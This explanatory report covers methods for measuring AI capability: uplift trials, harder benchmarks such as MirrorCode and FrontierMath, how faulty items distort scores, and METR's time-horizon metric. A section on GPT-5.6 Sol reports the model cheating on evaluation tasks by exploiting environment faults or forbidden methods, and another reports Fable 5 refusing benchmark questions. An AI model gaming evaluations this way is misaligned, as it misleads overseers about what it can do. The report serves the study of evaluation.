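An *uplift study* measures how much better or faster people work when they have AI. It can cover work that is hard to turn into separate benchmark items, and it can give a rough upper bound on the risk from a model. If people in a trial do no better with the model than without it, the model is unlikely to make similar people much more dangerous at that task. In METR's first trial, for example, which used data from early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower.

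Its next trial began in August 2025, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. The developers with the most to gain from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to understate the benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues concluded that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

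METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in November that avoided the first problem by giving everyone AI. Participants all had to reduce the running time of the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

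This is a clever design, and METR can repeat it as new models appear without having to find people willing to work unaided. But the pilot covered only one task, with an unusually clear measure of success. It also compared two models, so it can't show how much either adds to what people could do alone. The 1.8-times speed-up also doesn't show what Fable 5 can't do.

Nadgir and colleagues compared people working with and without AI. Five evaluators tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 50 sessions, half of them with an AI agent. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the others did. But all five evaluators had also co-written the study and may have wanted the agent to succeed, and the study did not check whether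 the reproduced results were correct. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the evaluator reported that the agent had done all the work by itself apart from the setup. When an agent does that much of the work, an uplift study is close to a test of the agent alone.

Expert judgment is quicker, but the Opus 4.6 survey shows how much the results depend on the questions. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. Those changes would make a survey more informative, but they wouldn't make it easier for people who have barely used a new model to judge the most it could do with better tools. Anthropic still expects to rely more on such judgments.

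Anthropic has also used comparisons between models. It concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. This is a sensible shortcut for a weaker model, but someone still has to establish what the most capable model can't do.

Outside auditors can see evidence that a developer would never publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough example so far. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

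That estimate depended on benchmarks, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed them. It fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In an earlier and much quicker assessment, of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. Auditors can interpret test results more independently than a developer can, but they still need tests that the models don't saturate.

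The weaker form of the fourth premise holds. Other evidence can support a judgment when tests are no longer sufficient, as it did for Mythos 5. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate R&D projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had shared a little supporting evidence. But METR added that it would need more evaluations, more time, and more information from Anthropic to judge more confidently.

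### Hard tests as training targets

Once a hard benchmark becomes well known, developers have a reason to work towards it. Nadgir and colleagues describe how, even without leaked answers, a team can see which items its agent fails and adjust the prompts, time limits or ways of recovering from errors until it passes. Some of those changes may help only on that benchmark. Burnham points out that something similar can happen by accident even with a secret test, if a company buys a training environment that closely resembles it.

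Nadgir and colleagues tested how well success on CORE-Bench v1.1 carried over to new tasks by giving 12 agents another 19, mostly from fields the original did not cover, such as physics and engineering. The agents scored between 84% and 100%. This is some evidence that they were not narrowly adapted to the original fields, but the new tasks had the same structure, so an agent tuned to that structure would have done well on both sets.

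Training towards a test tends to make a model look more capable than it is, so it does less damage when the score is used as an upper bound on the model's abilities than in most other uses. If a model still fails after its developer has trained it on similar tasks, the failure is better evidence of a real limit. If it passes, the developer may wrongly conclude that it has reached a dangerous level of capability. That mistake has drawbacks, but it is usually safer than wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is below that level.

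Public benchmarks are more worrying when they test a dangerous ability. A public benchmark for automating AI research, for example, gives every developer a convenient way to measure that ability, which could help them improve it. This is a reason to keep some of the hardest tests private.

### When an accurate result is no longer reassuring

The argument for harder benchmarks seems to depend on the assumption that the system will always fail a hard enough test, which may stop being true at some point. If a model can do a researcher's job, it will pass every valid test of that ability, and spending more on benchmarks won't produce a reassuring result. A developer that keeps commissioning harder tests until the model fails one would be moving the threshold.

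That point may be getting closer. The November assessment found that AI-assisted research was already speeding up at Anthropic, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. In its review of the Opus 4.6 decision, METR noted that AI progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments and people chose only the direction of research. By that reasoning, showing that AI could not fully replace a researcher would not rule out the risk.

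Harder tests would still be needed to recognise the change when it comes, since a saturated test can't measure how far a model has surpassed it. METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, could fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain. A test that only a system capable of full automation could pass would help settle the question either way.

If the model turned out to be capable of causing harm, the case for releasing it would have to rest on safeguards that work despite that capability. Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, published on February 10, shortly after the model's release, is an early attempt to make such a case.

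## How harder benchmarks are built, and how errors in them distort scores

Tests of reasoning have long followed one recipe: the items are all text, an expert can finish one in a few hours, a program can check the answer, and experts do better than AI. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called this recipe obsolete because the best models now do well on many tests built that way. He advises anyone who wants a harder test to give up at least one of the four features. Giving up any of them has a drawback, usually that the test is more expensive or its scores are harder to interpret.

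### Adding pictures

The easiest way to make a benchmark harder is to use more than text. Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and gave AI models the instruction manual. For each part, the models had to name the step that first used it. The best model scored about 40%, while informal trials suggested that a person could do the whole task in well under half an hour. A program can still grade such a test, and one person can make one in a week.

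These tests may not last, however. When all the items depend on one weakness, such as poor spatial reasoning, a single advance can make most of them easy. Burnham's examples of such tests included ARC-AGI, whose third version uses games. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 99.9% on that version, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

### Longer tasks: MirrorCode

Another option is to make the tasks longer, as in MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. The model gets the original program's documentation, some example inputs and a copy that it can run on any input but not read. It can also check its own version against a set of visible tests.

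The grader then moves the model's code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program and runs hundreds or thousands of tests. Every output must match the original program's exactly. According to Epoch AI, the model has never seen about a third of these tests, so it can't pass by storing a table of the right answers.

This design is attractive mainly because the same setup works for programs of almost any size. Tom Adamczewski told Epoch AI's podcast that it could in principle extend from utilities of ten lines to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions. The largest programs he had prepared by then had roughly 100,000 lines. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives launch scores of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 44% for GPT-5.5. Every model tested could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the largest.

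These scores depend heavily on the pass mark. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests, but they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's rule because they failed one test of a little-used command for changing dates. The Decoder reports that models typically pass at least 90% of the tests on programs they fail to rebuild, so a pass mark of 90% would turn most of those failures into successes.

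Long tasks are also expensive to run. One attempt at a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. MirrorCode's tasks are also unusually well defined. The model can always find out exactly what the program should do and how much work is left, which is rarely true of a real software project.

Contamination is also a concern, because the original programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they apparently had memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

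### Work that people have to judge

Benchmarks that don't require automatic grading can test writing, legal argument and mathematical proof. Burnham suggests using the systems people already have for judging each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Two judges scored each solution using detailed rubrics, which they refined as unexpected approaches came up. Google's solutions were anonymous and earned a gold-medal score. The organisers had spent decades developing this process, so the AI developers got very careful grading without having to develop a process themselves.

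For a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed problems from their research that they had solved but never published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Howlett (2026) writes in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got "six or seven" problems basically right.

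Unlike an answer-checking program, the referees could assess whether a proof was new and well explained, or ask for minor corrections to a flawed one. But their judgments were partly subjective, and the organisers would have to recruit referees again for every new model. This kind of grading therefore suits an occasional, careful assessment better than tracking progress from month to month.

### Problems that nobody has solved

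Finally, a benchmark can drop the requirement that experts do better than AI. Some tests measure how far a system can improve on a result. PostTrainBench, for example, scores AI systems on how well they train other models, so a system can still raise its score after matching the human result. Other tests use problems that no person has solved.

FrontierMath: Open Problems takes the second approach, using problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid, 668 entries wide, in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians had long failed to find one, but a program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

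This format excludes most of mathematics, where the usual goal is to prove a general statement. A checking program also can't confirm that the object a problem asks for doesn't exist. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that probably between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the checking programs could accept, so a model's failure on any one problem is very weak evidence about its ability. Epoch AI also doesn't give models a percentage score, since it retires each problem once someone solves it.

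Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems in July 2026, within its first year, but removed two others because their checking programs might have rejected correct solutions. Deciding who solved a problem can be harder than deciding whether the solution is right. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited a solution to three people and Claude. That month it also counted a famous algebra problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by people, because the mathematicians involved could not clearly separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone.

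Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids some of these difficulties. It consists of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A false statement is still a fair item because the model can earn credit by disproving it.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. With one attempt and a $300 budget per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget, so these scores don't put a firm limit on what the models can do. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

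Writing a proof in Lean adds difficulty beyond finding the argument. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, its proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to formalize a known result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore find a correct argument for a FrontierMath Erdős problem and still fail the item.

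### Hard for AI, hard for people, and important

An unsolved problem may be neither difficult nor important. Thomas Bloom, who chose the 68 problems and runs a website that catalogues over 1,200 Erdős problems, had previously criticised the use of his site as a benchmark. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, and their solutions were simple variations on known methods. They had remained open partly because few people had tried them. The unit distance conjecture, by contrast, was famous, and many mathematicians had worked on it.

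Even people who select benchmark problems carefully can misjudge their importance. In March 2026, AI solved a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems for the first time. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* says that Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, had tried several times to solve it and expected a solution to be publishable. Epoch AI later decided the problem was not notable enough and removed it.

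Whether a task is hard for current AI, hard for people, or important are separate questions:

| Task | Hard for AI in 2026? | Hard for people? | Is the answer important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding parts in a furniture manual | Yes, in May | No | Not in itself |
| FrontierMath's hardest known-answer problems | Not for the best models | Yes, often taking specialists days | Not in itself, since the answer is known |
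| Obscure Erdős problems | Sometimes not | Unclear, since few people had tried | Usually not |
| Bloom's 68 chosen problems | Yes, in September | Yes | Yes, to mathematicians in the field |

A benchmark maker who confuses these properties can easily test the wrong thing. Burnham mentions models' trouble with counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A benchmark of such quirks would be hard for AI for a while, but solving it would be little evidence of other abilities. By contrast, real work can be important and manageable for people yet still difficult for AI, like the tasks from Epoch AI's own work that Hong gave to models.

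### Keeping the items that models fail

The easiest way to make a test hard for AI is to try each proposed question on current models and keep only the ones they get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter before human experts reviewed the questions. The filter guarantees a low starting score, but it doesn't separate questions that need better reasoning from those that depend on an obscure fact, have two possible readings, or have an incorrect answer key.

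Filtering can therefore turn a small share of faulty items into a large one. Suppose that a share $e$ of the proposed items are faulty and that models always fail them. If the models solve a share $p$ of the sound items, the share of faulty items left after filtering is

$$e' = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-p)} .$$

Suppose 5% of the proposed items are faulty, and the items that models solve are removed. If the models solve half of the sound items and none of the faulty ones, about 10% of the remaining items will be faulty. That share rises to 21% if they solve 80% of the sound items, and to 51% if they solve 95%. People therefore need to check the remaining items more carefully as models improve.

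Filtering also exaggerates later progress. If a model solves an item half the time but happens to fail it during filtering, the item stays in the test. The same model will then solve it on about half of later attempts, so its score will rise even though the model hasn't improved.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are still far from 100%. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. Some of the 35% that Claude Fable 5.1 missed may be faulty questions that no model could answer correctly, so models may have less room for improvement than the scores suggest. If a fifth of all the questions were faulty, for example, a score of 65% would mean that the model had solved 81% of the sound ones.

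A model's own safeguards can have a similar effect. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an earlier version, Fable 5, refused 9% of the exam's questions in one test and still scored 53%, then the highest result, by answering 58% of the remaining questions correctly. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI let an older model answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, which gave a combined score of 93.18%. Counting the refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Unlike a question that no model can answer, a refusal lowers only one model's score, so it can change the ranking drastically.

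### The errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how much faulty items can distort scores. Its original version had 350 very hard mathematics problems with known answers, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and the 50 hardest in Tier 4. When it came out in November 2024, none of the six models tested solved more than 2%.

Early reviews suggested that few FrontierMath problems had errors. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) puts the first estimate at about one in 20, while Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives 7% to 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it released a second version after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

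Few people can check problems this difficult, which helps explain why the errors lasted so long. Models were sometimes marked wrong for correct answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a case from January 2026 in which a faulty grader had rejected correct solutions from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In another case, several models had correctly solved a public problem as written, but their answer didn't match the expected one because the problem contained a mistake.

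If a share $e$ of the items can't earn credit and a model solves a share $p$ of the others, its score is

$$s = (1-e)\,p \le 1-e .$$

Even a perfect model can't score above $1-e$. This *false ceiling* multiplies every score by the same factor, so it shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order. That fits what happened when Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

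With 42% of FrontierMath's problems faulty, the highest possible score would have been 58% if none of the faulty problems could earn credit. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 article that put less than 70% of the benchmark within reach of the models of the time, which between them had solved 57% at least once. If the faulty problems earned no credit, those models had already solved nearly all the sound ones. But some faulty problems may still have given credit, for example if an error in the wording didn't affect the expected answer.

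### How much of the rise the repairs explain

Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35.4% to 72.5% after the repairs. The second figure comes from LM Council, a third-party leaderboard, rather than Epoch AI. It is still fairly credible, because LM Council's score for Claude Fable 5, 87.8%, matches the one that OpenAI later published.

The repairs alone probably don't explain the whole rise. Epoch AI calculates Tier 4 scores on the private problems, which numbered 48 before the repairs and 41 afterwards. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists seven problems removed and 12 corrected. If all 12 corrected problems were private, 29 of the remaining 41 were sound from the start.

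A score of 35.4% on the old version means that GPT-5.5 solved 17 of 48 problems. If it could get no credit for the faulty ones, it solved 17 of the 29 sound ones, or 59%. If it then solved the corrected problems at the same rate, its new score would also be 59%. The same calculation is possible for Google's AI co-mathematician, another system with scores on both versions:

| System | Old score | Solved | Expected after repairs | Reported new score |
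|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 17 of 48 | 59% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 of 48 | 79% | 75.6% |

On these assumptions, the corrections explain about 23 of the 37 points that GPT-5.5 gained, and all of the gain for Google's system. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 corrected problems, adding them to its original 17 would give it only 29 of 41, or 71%. The rest of its gain may come from different test settings or from chance, since each of its two scores has a standard error of about 7 points. The corrected problems may also have been easier than the others. If they included either of the two public problems, the corrections would explain slightly less of the rise.

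OpenAI's connection to FrontierMath could also distort scores. The company funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model did better on the accessible problems, solving 52% of them and 42% of the held-out ones. The results showed no consistent sign that access had helped.

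The repaired Tier 4 separated the best models for only a few months. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems, or 97.6%. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol from an Epoch AI run later that month. On the old version, a model that solved every sound problem would have scored only about 60%. If several models had reached that score, researchers could easily have thought that progress had stalled, when in fact the models had no sound problems left to solve.

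## Task length as a measure of difficulty: METR's time horizon

A percentage score can't rise past 100%, and GPT-6 Astra came close to that limit on FrontierMath's hardest problems a few months after they were repaired. A percentage also doesn't show how large a task a system can handle. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a scale that rates each task by how long it takes a person. A system's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which researchers predict it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

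METR thought the results helped explain why AI systems were beating people on many benchmarks in early 2025 but doing little to automate anyone's daily work. The best systems, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do some tasks that take experts hours, but could reliably complete only tasks that take them a few minutes. Over the previous six years, the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

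### From human working times to a curve

METR's method starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has instructions and a result that a program can score. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR then hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

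Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success, $p$, on a task of length $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $t$, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. The formula gives 50% when $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope, $\beta$, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a single kind of task doesn't dominate the fit.

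The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln (h/t_{80})} .$$

Anyone who knows both horizons can therefore work out the slope. One of the models that METR evaluated before release, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its horizons were 2 hours 41 minutes at 50% and 31 minutes at 80%, which gives

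$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln (161/31)} \approx 0.84 .$$

With a slope of 0.84, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The curve predicts a success rate of 91% on ten-minute tasks and 29% on eight-hour ones. METR later listed a 50% horizon of 173 minutes for this model, which would make the slope 0.81.

It also puts the model's 99% horizon at 41 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the result. The published horizons are therefore little help in deciding which tasks are safe to hand over when a system has to be right nearly every time.

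### How the scale ran out of tasks

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but METR can measure one accurately only if it has tasks the model fails. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

METR had already enlarged the set in January. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the new version, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

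The new version raised the horizons of newer models and lowered those of older ones. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This made progress look faster, with the doubling time since 2023 dropping from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes in individual estimates to the different tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions don't measure quite the same thing.

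Claude Opus 4.6 soon took the measure close to its limit. In February 2026, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, but later revised this to 11 hours 59 minutes. The first estimate was too high because METR's software mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR removed the penalty on 3 March.

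Even the corrected figure of 12 hours is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure literally.

Other reasonable choices would have changed the estimate again. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few long machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of task, so its scores may well be genuine, but a handful of tasks shouldn't affect the estimate that much.

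The time horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. In another check, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Without those occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve fell more steeply. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

### Why the uncertainty is mostly upwards

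A shortage of long tasks mainly affects the upper end of the interval. If a model nearly always succeeds at one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon must be longer than an hour, and METR has plenty of one-hour tasks to confirm this. Only failures on longer tasks can rule out a horizon of a week or a month.

Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of two-hour tasks and the only other evidence is five tasks of 24 hours each. Drawing METR's curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

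| 24-hour tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 16 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 42 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 1,680 hours |

If the model solves two of the long tasks, its estimated horizon is 16 hours. The estimate would be 9 hours with one success, 42 with three, and over 1,600 with four. The more long tasks a model solves, the flatter the curve between the two points, and a flat curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task.

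METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and fitting the curve to each sample. Some samples leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed, and these produce very long horizons. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from a little under half the estimate to more than five times the estimate. Adding long tasks in version 1.1 lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

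Those additions were enough for only a few months. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Above that level, a time horizon no longer gives a useful upper bound.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

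Because METR has so few long tasks, its result can depend on how it handles a small number of attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the instructions ruled out.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, and by that rule GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours but left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

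Each way of scoring an attempt that involved cheating is open to objection. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, which is doubtful if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

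METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. The time horizon contributed little to that judgment. METR also believes that the rate of cheating can depend partly on the test itself, including the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's attempt to extend the measurements. The updated task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

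*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR found in 2025.

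These figures fit reasonably well with the earlier ones. Seven months of growth at the new rate, starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, would give about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI reported its first results for GPT-6 Astra. This is only a rough check, because the February figure was very uncertain and came from a different set of tasks.

The estimated lengths of the new tasks are another source of doubt. In its March analysis of the older set, METR compared researchers' estimates with the times people later took. It calculated that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Random errors of that size partly cancel out over many tasks. But if researchers tend to overestimate the length of very long tasks, the horizons of the best models will be too high, and adding more tasks with estimated times won't fix that.

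METR also included work that calls for judgment. In one exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Another exercise was to design new AI evaluations.

Accounts of the design exercise differ. Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which fits the verdict that none of the designs was useful. But Newsroom America, which reported that verdict, also quotes METR describing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both accounts could be accurate if a design can narrowly meet METR's standard without being one its researchers would use.

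Exercises like these are hard to place on the time-horizon curve, which requires a clear pass or fail for every attempt. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects that trends on such work will remain difficult to establish. Developers can use automatic scoring to train models on coding and mathematics, but this is much harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A doubling time measured on automatically scored tasks therefore may not hold for choosing a research direction.

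### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for a task, not how long an AI system can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with this horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but it may always solve some and always fail others.

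A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in METR's set. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes people may not be a good measure of its difficulty. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, it found only a weak relationship between how long a question took people and whether AI could answer it.

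### People without context, and tasks without mess

METR times people who are new to each task, whereas an employee doing similar work usually knows the code, the colleagues and the project's purpose. An employee might finish in half an hour what takes METR's contractor two hours. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do what an experienced professional does in a day.

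This makes the comparison fair, since the AI also starts without context. But a developer can't use METR's chart directly to tell which of its employees' tasks a model could take over, because tasks that take an experienced employee two hours may correspond to much longer ones on METR's scale.

METR's tasks are also "cleaner" than most paid work because, like other benchmark items, they are self-contained and clearly specified. METR's original study found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and a later one found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. This is a more serious problem than missing context because it affects whether the AI succeeds, not only how long the task would take a person.

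*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR-style time horizons for particular models with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies. Naam derived the estimates from Epoch AI's composite index. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

This is better evidence against careless extrapolation than against METR's measurements, since METR did not measure the horizons Naam used. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing file or an impossible request. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. With the slope calculated above, that would cut GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon from 31 minutes to 6.

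A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain a fivefold gap. A 33-fold gap would require a larger share, or some other difference between METR's tasks and real ones. Naam's article lists impossible tasks among the objections to its argument.

### Uncertain human times

One person's time on a task is a noisy measure of the task's length, even when the person is skilled and the task is clear. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts take within a factor of about three of the true length. For 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, METR had no usable human times and relied on expert estimates instead.

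Some of the longest recorded task times are too long by chance, so the longest tasks are probably a little easier than they appear. METR estimated that without noise in the task times, the 50% horizons of the best models might be about 30% lower, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

The way METR treats failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If four people try a task and only the quickest finishes, METR uses only that person's time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections could roughly cancel out, but neither is precise enough to rely on.

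The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR may have introduced such an error by using stronger programmers for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

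### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

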